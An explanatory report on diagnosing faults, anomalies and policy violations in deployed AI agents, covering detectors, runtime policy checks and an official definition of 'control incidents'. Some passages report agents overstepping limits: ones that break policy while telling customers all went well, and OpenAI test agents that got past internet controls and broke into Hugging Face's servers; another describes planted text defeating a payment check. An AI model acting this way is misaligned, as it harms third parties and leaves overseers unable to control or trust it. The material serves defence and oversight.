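*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar investigation at OpenAI after complaints about its programming agent, Codex. The team improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware behind it. They also tested every type of hardware, found slight problems on some older machines and removed those machines. A separate bug, in the code that constrains the model's output to a required structure, made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's TPU fault had caused almost the same symptom, so an engineer could not have identified the faulty component from the symptom alone. The Codex team found no single large fault behind the complaints and attributed part of the problem to changes in use, such as longer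 conversations that the system had to summarise repeatedly.

### Data faults

A data pipeline turns raw records into the fields that a model reads. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, using fields that include how much each person has listened recently. If the listening figures drop to zero for many subscribers, perhaps those people have lost interest and more of them will leave. But the pipeline may instead have failed to match people with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The model receives similar numbers in both cases, even though nothing about the subscribers has changed in the second.

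Assuming the wrong cause can be worse than ignoring the change. Leest and colleagues tried two established methods for estimating the model's current F1 score before anyone knows which customers have left. One method assumes that the customers have changed. Its average error was 0.01 when listening had really declined, but 0.16 when the matching had failed. The other assumes that only the records have changed, and its error was 0.05 after the failed match but 0.41 after the real decline. When both occurred together, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, while assuming that the score had not changed gave an error of 0.06.

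To tell such cases apart, an operator needs records of what the pipeline did as well as the values it produced. Leest and colleagues list six common faults and a useful record for each:

- **Missing field:** a flag, set before the pipeline fills the gap, that the value was absent.
- **Failed match between tables:** a flag for each row that found no partner.
- **Stale copy:** the age of the copy that the model used.
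- **Delayed events:** the time between a prediction and the latest event that the pipeline had processed.
- **Changed conversion:** the raw input next to the resulting value, so that an engineer can compare them over time.
- **Partial software update:** the version that processed each row.

Mis-scaled fields belong under changed conversions. If an update makes the retailer's order table store prices in pence while the agent still reads them as pounds, a £40 kettle appears to cost £4,000, and the agent sends the refund for human approval. The raw payment record still shows £40. Drift, such as a real change in what customers buy, would not make the two records differ.

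The size of a data fault is a poor guide to its effect. A whole group of columns may disappear and hardly matter, while a short delay in one field does serious damage. Leest and colleagues therefore estimate the repair gain, which is how much the model's performance would improve if engineers fixed one fault and left everything else as it is now. In their notation, the gain from repairing operation j is

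V(G_E, M_E[j ← R]) − V(G_E, M_E).

Here V is performance, G_E is the current population and M_E is the current state of the pipeline. [j ← R] means operation j goes back to its state in an earlier reference period. If one repair would raise the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.70 and another would raise it from 0.62 to 0.63, the first should normally take priority, even if the second affects more rows.

They estimate these values by reproducing the current faults in older data with known outcomes. In their experiments, separating changes in the population from changes in the pipeline generally improved the estimates. However, the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had already identified them. The method is more useful for ranking known faults than for finding new ones.

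### Model faults

A model can make false statements, often called hallucinations, even when its infrastructure is sound and its data is correct. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of hallucination, which imply different tests. Rawte and colleagues define it as unreliable text that contradicts known facts, so an operator can check the text against a trusted record. Gallifant and colleagues include content unrelated to the prompt, so the operator needs the prompt as well as the answer. Yang and colleagues describe hallucination as a form of dishonesty in which a model gives an uncertain answer too confidently. To test for this, an operator would compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

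The most practical check for the refund agent is to compare each factual claim it makes with the order record or the refund policy. For example, the agent might tell a customer that damaged goods qualify for a refund within 14 days when the policy says 30. If the trace shows that the agent received the right document, the model is the likely source of the error.

Bias is harder to find because each answer may look fine on its own. The operator can send pairs of complaints that differ only in one detail, such as the customer's name or region, and compare the decisions. This takes many pairs because a model's answers vary anyway. Suppose the agent approves 90% of claims from one group and 84% from another. With 50 claims per group, the six-point difference is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 per group, it is about four standard errors, and the operator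 should look for a cause. A steady bias may never trigger a statistical alarm, so the operator has to run this test deliberately.

### Agent faults

An agent can fail even if its model gives sensible answers to individual questions. Wang and colleagues divide anomalies in agent systems into five kinds within one agent and six between agents. They classify anomalies by where the problem appears, so their scheme covers several of the layers above and includes attacks.

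| Kind of anomaly | What happens | Layer or class |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one agent** | | |
| Reasoning | The model produces false or unfounded statements | Model |
| Planning | The plan is unworkable or relies on a tool that does not exist | Model or agent |
| Action | The agent picks the wrong tool, or the call fails | Agent or infrastructure |
| Memory | Early instructions drop out of the context, or a search of stored notes brings back the wrong one | Agent or data pipeline |
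| Environment | The machine runs short of processing power or other resources | Infrastructure |
| **Between agents** | | |
| Task specification | The instructions are vague, or roles are unclear | Agent |
| Security | An attacker corrupts an agent or its messages | Attack |
| Communication | Agents send so many messages that they slow or stop the task | Agent |
| Trust | An agent accepts another agent's message without checking it | Agent |
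| Emergent behaviour | The group does something that no single agent's behaviour explains | Agent |
| Termination | Agents stop too early, or keep delegating without end | Agent |

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a memory fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each change. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the system deleted reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less of this record, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also made the system reprocess text that it would otherwise have cached, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowances faster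 than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Two other changes in the same period also led to complaints. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and later told the model to keep its text short. The second change lowered one test score by 3%. Both changes worked as designed, so they were poor design decisions more than broken components. Anthropic reversed both.

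### Which step was faulty?

When an agent fails a task, its trace may contain dozens of steps that look reasonable. Wang and colleagues report a counterfactual definition of the faulty step, one that depends on what would have happened if a single step had been different. They credit the definition to Who&When, a collection of annotated failures in multi-agent systems.

Let s be a trace, and let f(s) be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let g(s, i) be the trace after someone replaces step i with a correct step. Step i is faulty if

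f(s) = 0 and f(g(s, i)) = 1.

Suppose a customer reports that a £40 kettle arrived broken, and the task succeeds only if the customer gets £40 back. The agent takes five steps and pays £25.

| Step i | What the agent did | f(g(s, i)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the complaint about the kettle | 0 |
| 2 | Opened the same customer's order for a £25 toaster | 1 |
| 3 | Checked the policy, which allows a full refund for damaged goods | 0 |
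| 4 | Set the refund at £25 | 0 |
| 5 | Paid £25 and closed the case | 0 |

Replacing steps 1 and 3 changes nothing because they were already correct. Step 2 is the fault, because if the agent opens the kettle order at that step and then continues, it sets the refund at £40 and pays it.

The values for steps 4 and 5 depend on what counts as a "correct" step. Given the toaster order, £25 was the right amount to enter at step 4. But if a correct step 4 means entering the amount the customer is actually owed, correcting step 4 this way would also rescue the task, and the definition would select both steps. An investigator can avoid this by judging each step only on the information available at that point, or by choosing the earliest step whose correction works.

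The investigator also has to rerun the later steps after the correction. If they changed step 2 but kept the recorded steps 3 to 5, the agent would still pay £25. Since a language model can act differently each time, one successful rerun is weak evidence. A better test is to rerun the trace from step 2 several times with the correction and several times without it. If nine of ten corrected runs succeed and only one of ten unchanged runs does, step 2 is very likely the problem. If half the unchanged runs also succeed, the original failure may have been partly bad luck.

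Such reruns require a saved copy of the agent's memory and environment at each step, which Wang and colleagues recommend keeping. They also require a test version of the payments tool, because restoring the agent's memory does not return money that has left the account.

Some failures have more than one faulty step. If the agent opens the wrong order and later pays the wrong customer, correcting either step alone leaves the task a failure, so neither counts as faulty under the definition. The definition also identifies only the step that went wrong, and the cause may lie elsewhere. For example, the agent may have opened the toaster order because the kettle was missing from an out-of-date table.

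### When a completed task contains a fault

Wang and colleagues argue that the counterfactual definition is too narrow. An agent's work depends heavily on its initial prompt, and a completed task can still contain a fault such as a hallucination. For example, the refund agent might skip the policy check, invent a rule that all kettles qualify for a refund, and pay the correct £40. Here f(s) = 1, so no step counts as faulty under the definition, but the same rule could cause a wrong payment the next day.

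Their own, wider definition, like the one in *Agent System Operations*, counts as an anomaly anything that interrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, whether it occurs before, during or after execution. This includes a badly written prompt and an answer that turns out to be wrong after the agent reports success. Whether it includes the lucky £40 refund depends on the word "effective", which Wang and colleagues do not define precisely. The task was completed effectively if only the customer's money matters, but not if the retailer also requires the agent to follow its policy. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which parts of the process count.

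### TrajAD: finding the first bad step

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for faults in an agent's process, including in traces that reach the right result. They distinguish three kinds of fault. In a task failure, the agent reasons badly or takes a wrong action. In process inefficiency, it finishes but wastes steps, perhaps by looking up the same order three times. In unwarranted continuation, it carries on when the task is impossible or already complete, for example if a refund agent pays a customer whom a colleague has already refunded.

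Real traces rarely come with a label on the faulty step, so Liu and colleagues created traces that did. They started with successful traces from 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and the control of simulated bodies. In each trace they chose a step, usually in the middle, and inserted a fault, such as a false assumption, a pointless detour or a signal that the task was finished. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as if the fault had happened. Because the researchers had chosen the faulty step, they knew the correct label. They produced 31,742 faulty traces and paired each with its original, for a total of 63,484 traces.

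TrajAD is a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained to detect whether a trace is anomalous and to identify the first bad step. On traces held back from training, it reached a macro-F1 score of 81.8%, the average of its F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces. The same model scored 70.4% without the extra training.

Locating the fault was harder. To score, a model had to give the exact step number and a description of the error that at least roughly matched the correct one. TrajAD scored 53.8%, and the best untrained model scored 9.1%. When the description was not required, models could score around 71.5%, often by guessing the right step without recognising the error. The comparison included only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how well the far larger models available in late 2026 locate faults.

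To see whether the skill transferred, Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without any traces from simulated bodies, then tested it on those traces. It scored 83.1% at detecting anomalies, close to the 83.8% of a version that had trained on such traces, but only 38.3% at locating them, compared with 52.5%. An operator might therefore use TrajAD on a new kind of agent to decide which traces to examine, but should be cautious about using it to choose the step to rerun.

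### Trajectory Guard: a faster alarm

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a detector designed to be fast enough to check an agent's plan before the agent acts. Like TrajAD, it also needed artificial faults, so GPT-5 was used to insert one to three steps into normal traces that looked plausible but did not belong. In one example, a telecoms customer wanted to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, and the altered trace also included a search for new applications to download.

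The detector is a small neural network that learns from normal traces only. One part converts the task into a list of 128 numbers, and another reads the steps in order and converts them into a second list. Training brings the two lists closer together when the steps belong to the task and pushes them apart when they do not. The network also tries to reconstruct the original steps from the second list. A poor match suggests the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests a plan that makes little sense in itself. The training objective combines both errors:

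L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

On a balanced validation set, the combination reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps scored no more than 0.69 in the main test, because one odd step has little effect on an average.

In the main test, Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on traces written as ordinary-language commands and 0.94 on structured tool calls. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the normal traces in the first group and 4% in the second. It took about 32 milliseconds per trace, while language models used as judges took 557 to 892. The most accurate judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, scored slightly higher overall, 0.95 against 0.92. Trajectory Guard does worse on long traces because it compresses every trace into 128 numbers, whatever its length.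 Its F1 score was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten. It classifies the whole trace and does not locate the faulty step.

### Do artificial faults resemble real ones?

Artificial faults are convenient because the researcher knows exactly where each one is. Human reviewers of 500 TrajAD traces agreed with 96.2% of the labels for the type of fault and 94.5% of the labels for its location. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but not that real agents make the same mistakes or make them as often.

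A detector may also learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the faults. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and therefore tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It caught 92% of 184 failures from Who&When, which is encouraging because GPT-5 had not inserted them. It also caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous traces from a security benchmark, although those are better evidence about attacks than about faults. Neither collection contained normal traces, so the results include no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

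The proportion of faults in TrajAD is also artificial. Half of its traces are faulty, and a working agent would produce far fewer faults. As with TraceAegis, a smaller share of the alarms would therefore be correct in daily use.

The biggest gap between artificial and real faults is probably in the kinds of fault that researchers think of inserting. Each of TrajAD's artificial traces has one known point where the fault starts. Anthropic's misrouting fault made some answers worse across many conversations, and its memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Nobody would have found the misrouting by searching a single trace for an illogical step. Artificial faults are still useful for training a detector and for rejecting one that misses simple errors. To estimate how many real faults a detector will miss, an operator needs traces from its own past failures, including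 those that customers noticed first. It also needs a representative sample of normal work to measure false alarms.

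## When is an anomaly a policy violation?

Engineers confirm a policy violation by comparing an action with a rule that applied to it, whereas they confirm a fault by comparing what the system did with what a repaired version would do. An unusual action is not a violation unless it breaks a rule, and an action that breaks a rule is a violation even if it happens every day. An investigator therefore has to find the rule before deciding whether an event violated policy.

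### Which rule, and who broke it?

At least five kinds of rule apply to a working AI system.

| Kind of rule | Possible breach at the retailer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Staff paste customers' addresses into an outside chatbot without a legal basis | Prompts, the contract with the chatbot's supplier |
| Model provider's usage policy | A customer gets the refund agent to write material that the provider forbids | Conversation logs, the provider's terms |
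| The organisation's own rules | The agent pays £140 without approval | Payment and approval records |
| Access permissions | An employee reads payroll data with a colleague's password | Logins, account settings |
| Scope of the task | The agent reads a customer's entire order history to settle a complaint about one kettle | The trace, including the original request |

An action can satisfy one of these rules and breach another. The supervisor who switched off the 30-day limit on returns had the password to do so but lacked the authority. Task scope is often the hardest rule to check because nobody has written it down. The refund agent needs access to every order, since any customer might complain, but a complaint about a kettle normally justifies opening only one order. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for governing company AI, describes a customer-support agent that calls a tool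 with wider permissions than the person it is working for. An access log would show only a successful, authorised call.

According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), the European Data Protection Board has clarified that prompts often contain personal data protected by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An employee who ignores a company ban on outside chatbots may therefore create a legal problem as well as a disciplinary one.

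The right response to a policy violation depends on whether the violator is a customer, an employee or an agent. If a customer opens a second account to claim a one-per-household voucher, the retailer can cancel the voucher. If an employee breaks a rule, a manager can find out why. Nobody can discipline an agent, so its operator has to change its instructions, its permissions or the checks around it. If an agent significantly breaches the operator's limits without being told to, that is also a control incident. The trace should record who gave each instruction, because if a supervisor orders an agent to waive the returns limit, the violation is the supervisor's.

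An agent may violate a policy while appearing to complete its task successfully. Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, as an airline's customer-service agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). The airline's tools would carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that broke the airline's policy. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. For example, the agent might cancel a ticket that was not eligible for cancellation and tell the customer that everything had gone well.

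### Common breaches and rare permitted actions

Employees' use of unapproved AI tools, often called shadow AI, is so common that a statistical detector could easily learn to treat it as normal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. The figures come from different surveys, so they do not show a trend.

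A detector trained on a month in which half a company's staff pasted documents into a banned chatbot might flag the first person to try the approved tool.

Agents can break rules just as routinely. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an agent with a 26-billion-parameter model on the same set of airline tasks. Of the agent's calls that changed something, such as a booking, 66.3% violated the airline's policy.

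Conversely, a rare action may break no rule. Perhaps once a year the retailer refunds £900 for a fridge, with a manager's approval. The amount is far outside the usual range, but the rules allow it. A statistical model of normal behaviour can flag the refund, but the retailer can confirm that it is permitted only by checking the rule and the approval record. The retailer still needs the model for cases that its rules do not cover, such as the 600 small refunds.

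Shadow AI is hard to recognise, even for someone looking for it. An AI agent on a laptop typically keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands, but so does an ordinary software installer. Canale and Soulis point out that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They tested two detection rules based only on behaviour, and both flagged every twin. Their own detector also checks which service the program contacts, how it is configured and what is installed on the machine. It flagged none of the twins and found each of 12 artificial agents in most of five runs.

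The test took place on one workstation, and an agent that connected only now and then showed up in about one scan in three. Even after finding an agent, the company needs a list of approved tools to know whether anyone has broken a rule. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, in which 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy. Employees at those organisations had no AI policy to violate, though they could still break the law or exceed their permissions.

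People who use banned tools often have understandable reasons. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom felt that giving up AI would make them slower than their colleagues. Three used it on a personal laptop to avoid using it on a company device, so a detector on the company's machines would not have found them.

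### Turning a refund limit into a runtime check

A runtime check is software that tests an action against a rule while the system is running, preferably before the action takes effect. To enforce the retailer's rule, "No refund above £100 without approval," an engineer has to specify four things.

| Part of the check | For the refund limit |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent asks the payments tool to refund more than £100 |
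| Evidence | The amount requested, and a manager's approval for the same order and amount, less than an hour old and not yet used |
| Decision | Pay if there is a matching approval; otherwise hold the payment and ask a manager |
| Record | Time, agent, order, amount, version of the rule, approval number, decision and reason |

Suppose the agent requests a £140 refund at 2:00 pm. The check finds no approval and holds the payment. A manager approves it at 2:05, and the agent pays at 2:06. If the agent receives no confirmation and tries again at 2:07, the check blocks the second payment because the first used up the approval. The same check prevents both an unapproved refund and a duplicate one caused by a slow payments service.

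Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already lets customers write such rules in a policy language called Cedar and enforces them at the gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows how easily a rule's meaning can change when it is turned into code. In its example of a refund tool, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500 that the written rule allows. Testing that amount would reveal the error. AWS also offers a mode that records whether each request would have been allowed under a rule, without blocking any.

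A policy check can flag harmless behaviour when the records it relies on are incomplete. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs. Each rule required an earlier approval or confirmation for some kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. In one collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs, mainly because the recordings contained no approvals. Without recorded approvals, a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. In the banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

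The evidence also has to come from a source that an attacker or the agent cannot easily alter. Kekatos and colleagues tested a check that looked for signs in the trace that a payment's recipient was legitimate. An attacker could defeat the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged by planting a single line of text. Accepting the recipient's details only from the tool lookup that produced them blocked this attack without adding false alarms. Similarly, the retailer's check should read approvals from the approvals system and ignore a message in which the agent says a manager agreed.

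Writing hundreds of checks by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract them from written policies. Many of the results were unusable. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups needed for authentication. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. Their system, NOMOS, tests each proposed rule against a description of the available tools and uses no language model for this step. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

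With the remaining rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's state-changing calls, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. Strict rules also blocked some legitimate work. In a separate banking test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill itself. NOMOS blocked the payment because its rule allowed only recipients whom the user had named or paid before.

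*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also tested checks of this kind on airline and retail tasks from the same family, but found no significant effect. Reddy and colleagues found that four handwritten checks raised the airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from one check. That check was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. They saw little benefit in a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden actions. An operator should therefore find out what its tools already enforce, then measure each check separately.

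### When every step complies

A sequence of actions can break a rule even if every action passes its own check. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) call such cases "compositional policy violations" in their paper of the same name.

For example, an office needs twelve laptops at £1,000 each, and any purchase above £5,000 requires a manager's approval. Its purchasing agent places three orders of four laptops each, so every order falls below the threshold.

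| Order | Amount | Check on the single order | Running total | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,000 | Pass | £4,000 | Pass |
| 2 | £4,000 | Pass | £8,000 | Needs approval |
| 3 | £4,000 | Pass | £12,000 | Needs approval |

Each order is for £4,000, which is within the £5,000 limit, but the three orders total £12,000. A more accurate check on single orders would not help, because no single order contains the total. A check on the running total would stop the second order, when the office has spent only £4,000.

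Whether this is a breach depends on what the company means by a "purchase". The agent has complied if each order counts separately, but not if the twelve laptops count as one purchase. The company therefore has to define which orders belong together, perhaps those for similar goods within 30 days. Too broad a definition would combine the laptops with unrelated office chairs, while one that combined only orders from the same supplier would be easy to avoid by using several suppliers.

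The three orders also do not show anyone's intent. An employee may have told the agent to split the purchase to avoid asking for approval, or the supplier's website may have limited customers to four laptops per order. Kurady and colleagues focus on cases where nobody is trying to evade the rule. They describe four mechanisms, mostly with examples from insurance, and match each to a repair.

| Mechanism | Example | Repair |
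|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Several steps each remove an item from a list of four exceptions, leaving fewer than the three that would send the case to a senior person | Trace the count back to the original evidence |
| Threshold laundering | A customer's past losses of $210,000 pass a check with a $250,000 limit, then a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the existing check on the final figure |
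| Cumulative sum violation | Three purchases of $90 each satisfy a $100 limit but exceed a daily limit of $250 | Add a check on the total |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries omit four of five important facts before a person reviews the case | Return to the original documents and decide from them |

The laptop purchase is a cumulative sum violation. Threshold laundering looks similar, but there the company already has the right check and runs it too early. An engineer therefore has to move or repeat the existing check to fix threshold laundering, but write a new one to fix a cumulative sum violation.

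In context collapse, each summary can be accurate and still mislead. In the insurance example, a summary keeps a past loss of $180,000 but drops the note that the loss is "under investigation". The human reviewer then approves the policy using a file that no longer contains the reasons for caution. Training the reviewer to be more sceptical would not restore the missing facts.

Authority creep is harder to define. Kurady and colleagues count only steps that make a judgement and exclude those that merely correct an error, such as deleting a duplicate record. This distinction is difficult to apply even in their own example. One step finds that two addresses are the same property, another matches a loss to a claim already on file, and a third decides that a discrepancy is too small to matter. If the first two are simple corrections, there were only two real exceptions, and the case never needed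 to go to a senior person. An investigator would have to decide whether they are corrections before calling the result a violation.

The detector in the paper is only a proposal. It would collect a complete record of the workflow, reconstruct the relevant figures from the original data, test each step and the whole sequence, and then identify which of the four mechanisms was at work. Kurady and colleagues report no tests of it, so its accuracy and false positive rate are unknown, but they list several ways it could fail. If an earlier step deleted the original evidence, the detector could not recalculate anything. If buyers used several accounts, it might add up the wrong orders. Where a rule calls for judgement, a language model in the detector might repeat the mistake of the model it was checking.

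Simpler checks on sequences are already available. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that blocks transfers once their total within five minutes reaches a set amount. However, the rule adds up transfers only within one session, so a caller can reset the total by starting a new one. If the purchasing agent placed each laptop order in a separate session, each session's total would be £4,000. To catch the split, the company would have to add up the buyer's or department's orders across sessions.

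*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a research system that goes further. Its rules can trace an action back through the messages and decisions of several agents. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the success rate on six selected airline and retail tasks from 58% to 98%. Trace-level checks therefore look practical, but six tasks are too few to show how well the checks would handle the variety of a real company's purchases.

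### MI9: drift as a warning

A change in an agent's behaviour may deserve attention before anyone knows which rule, if any, the agent has broken. MI9, a governance framework by Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), handles rule breaches and behavioural changes separately.

MI9 uses finite-state machines for rules about sequences of events. These programs move between a fixed set of states as events occur. In one example, a request for a bank transfer moves the program from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves the transfer within 60 seconds, the program moves to an accepted state. Otherwise, MI9 can report a violation and start a response.

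MI9 treats alerts about drift in an agent's behavior as "risk factors rather than direct policy violations". To detect drift, it learns what the agent normally does for each of its goals. It then compares the recent mix and order of events with that baseline using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two patterns are identical and larger the more they differ. For continuous quantities such as response times, it tests statistically whether recent and older values are likely to come from the same population.

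It is sensible to distinguish anomalies from policy violations. On the day of a product recall, a refund agent might make far more payments and consult the recall notice instead of the usual returns policy. Its pattern of tool calls would change sharply, but it would be doing its job. Calling the change a violation would falsely record that the agent had broken policy.

An operator can still act on a risk factor. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent starts taking positions of unusual sizes although its stated goal has not changed. MI9 increases monitoring and limits the size of the agent's trades until a person has reviewed them. The record should show this as a precaution. Drift detection would miss an agent that had broken the same rule since its first day, but the finite-state machine could catch it if somebody had written the rule.

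The evidence for MI9 comes from 1,033 artificial scenarios, in which it detected 99.81% of violations. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The paper also defines the false positive rate as the share of alarms that were wrong, rather than the usual share of normal cases wrongly flagged, so the low rate it reports does not show how often MI9 would interrupt normal work.

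### Vague rules, conflicts and exceptions

Many written rules are too vague to translate directly into code. AWS, whose service can convert plain English into Cedar, warns that policies must be "clear and unambiguous". In the airline tests, the policy required the customer's confirmation before certain changes, and the violation rate depended on how that phrase was interpreted. Under a strict reading, 66.3% of the agent's state-changing calls were violations, compared with 36.8% of the same calls under a more permissive reading that accepted confirmation for a batch of changes.

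If the retailer's policy allows "a reasonable goodwill payment", the company could let the agent pay up to £20 and send anything larger to a person. Part of the rule can then be checked, and someone with the authority to decide makes the difficult judgement. If staff cannot agree whether a past payment was reasonable, the investigator should record the case as unclear and ask the rule's owner to clarify it. Counting it as a breach would make the violation figures look more certain than they are.

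Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the agent to refund recalled products immediately, while another forbids any refund above £100 without approval, and a customer returns a recalled coffee machine that cost £150. In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, and the system refuses any action that no rule permits. The result is predictable, but it may be wrong if the retailer has a legal duty to pay promptly. Software can apply an order of priority, but the organisation has to choose that order, and its internal rules cannot excuse a breach of the law.

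An authorised exception differs from a breach because someone with the power to waive the rule has done so for a particular case. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if the system has recorded an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. The refund approval likewise specifies the order and amount. Otherwise, the agent could use approval for a £140 toaster to refund a £900 fridge. AWS's counting function counts events but cannot check whether they came from different people, so one manager could satisfy a rule that requires two approvals by approving the same payment twice.

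AI use that breaks a policy is harder to classify when a manager informally tolerates it. One participant in the study of blind and low-vision professionals, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times because the work seemed better. Unless that person had authority to waive the policy, the use was still a violation. But using a tool with a superior's knowledge and no objection is different from hiding it, so the record should include what the superior knew. If many managers do the same, the company is not enforcing its written rule, and a detector that reports every breach will produce alerts that nobody intends to act on.

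## How should an AI agent's uninstructed harmful actions be classed?

Suppose the refund agent starts skipping the check that goods have been returned so it can clear its queue. This violates policy, but no supervisor ordered it, and the tendency may come from the model's training, which makes it look like a fault. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition of "control incidents", their term for significant cases of this kind.

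### The October 2026 definition

NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", their term for what most other bodies call AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

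A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If the refund agent tries to pay £900 that nobody has claimed and the payments tool blocks the payment, the retailer loses nothing but learns what the agent might do without that block.

The definitions come from a set of ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. Among other things, the agencies advise operators to state the limits of a task in the agent's instructions, to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to verify containment before restarting an agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The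 agencies left severity scores for future work, so each operator has to decide what counts as "significant".

### Who gave the instruction, and where did the harm start?

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies count an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into its model. The refund agent's skipped check could therefore belong to several classes.

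| Why the agent skipped the check | Did someone direct it? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor told it to | Yes, a member of staff | Policy violation by the supervisor |
| A customer's message contained a hostile instruction | Yes, an attacker | Attack |
| A bug deleted the rule from the agent's context | No | System fault, and possibly a control incident |
| The agent had the rule but wanted to clear the queue | No | Control incident, if significant |
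| The agent tried to skip the check, but other software stopped it | No | Near-miss, if the risk was real |

The case of the deleted rule shows that the definition is quite loose, because it depends on whether anyone directed the action, not on whether the agent had the rule in its context. Read literally, it would include many wrong refunds caused by an ordinary software bug. An investigator should check whether a limit was in the agent's context before deciding that the agent ignored it.

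The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. That target can be an AI system. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to. But some control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

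### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had to exploit a given program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck began to look for solutions elsewhere.

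Since May, agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving notes for one another in a software store they could all reach. In July, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

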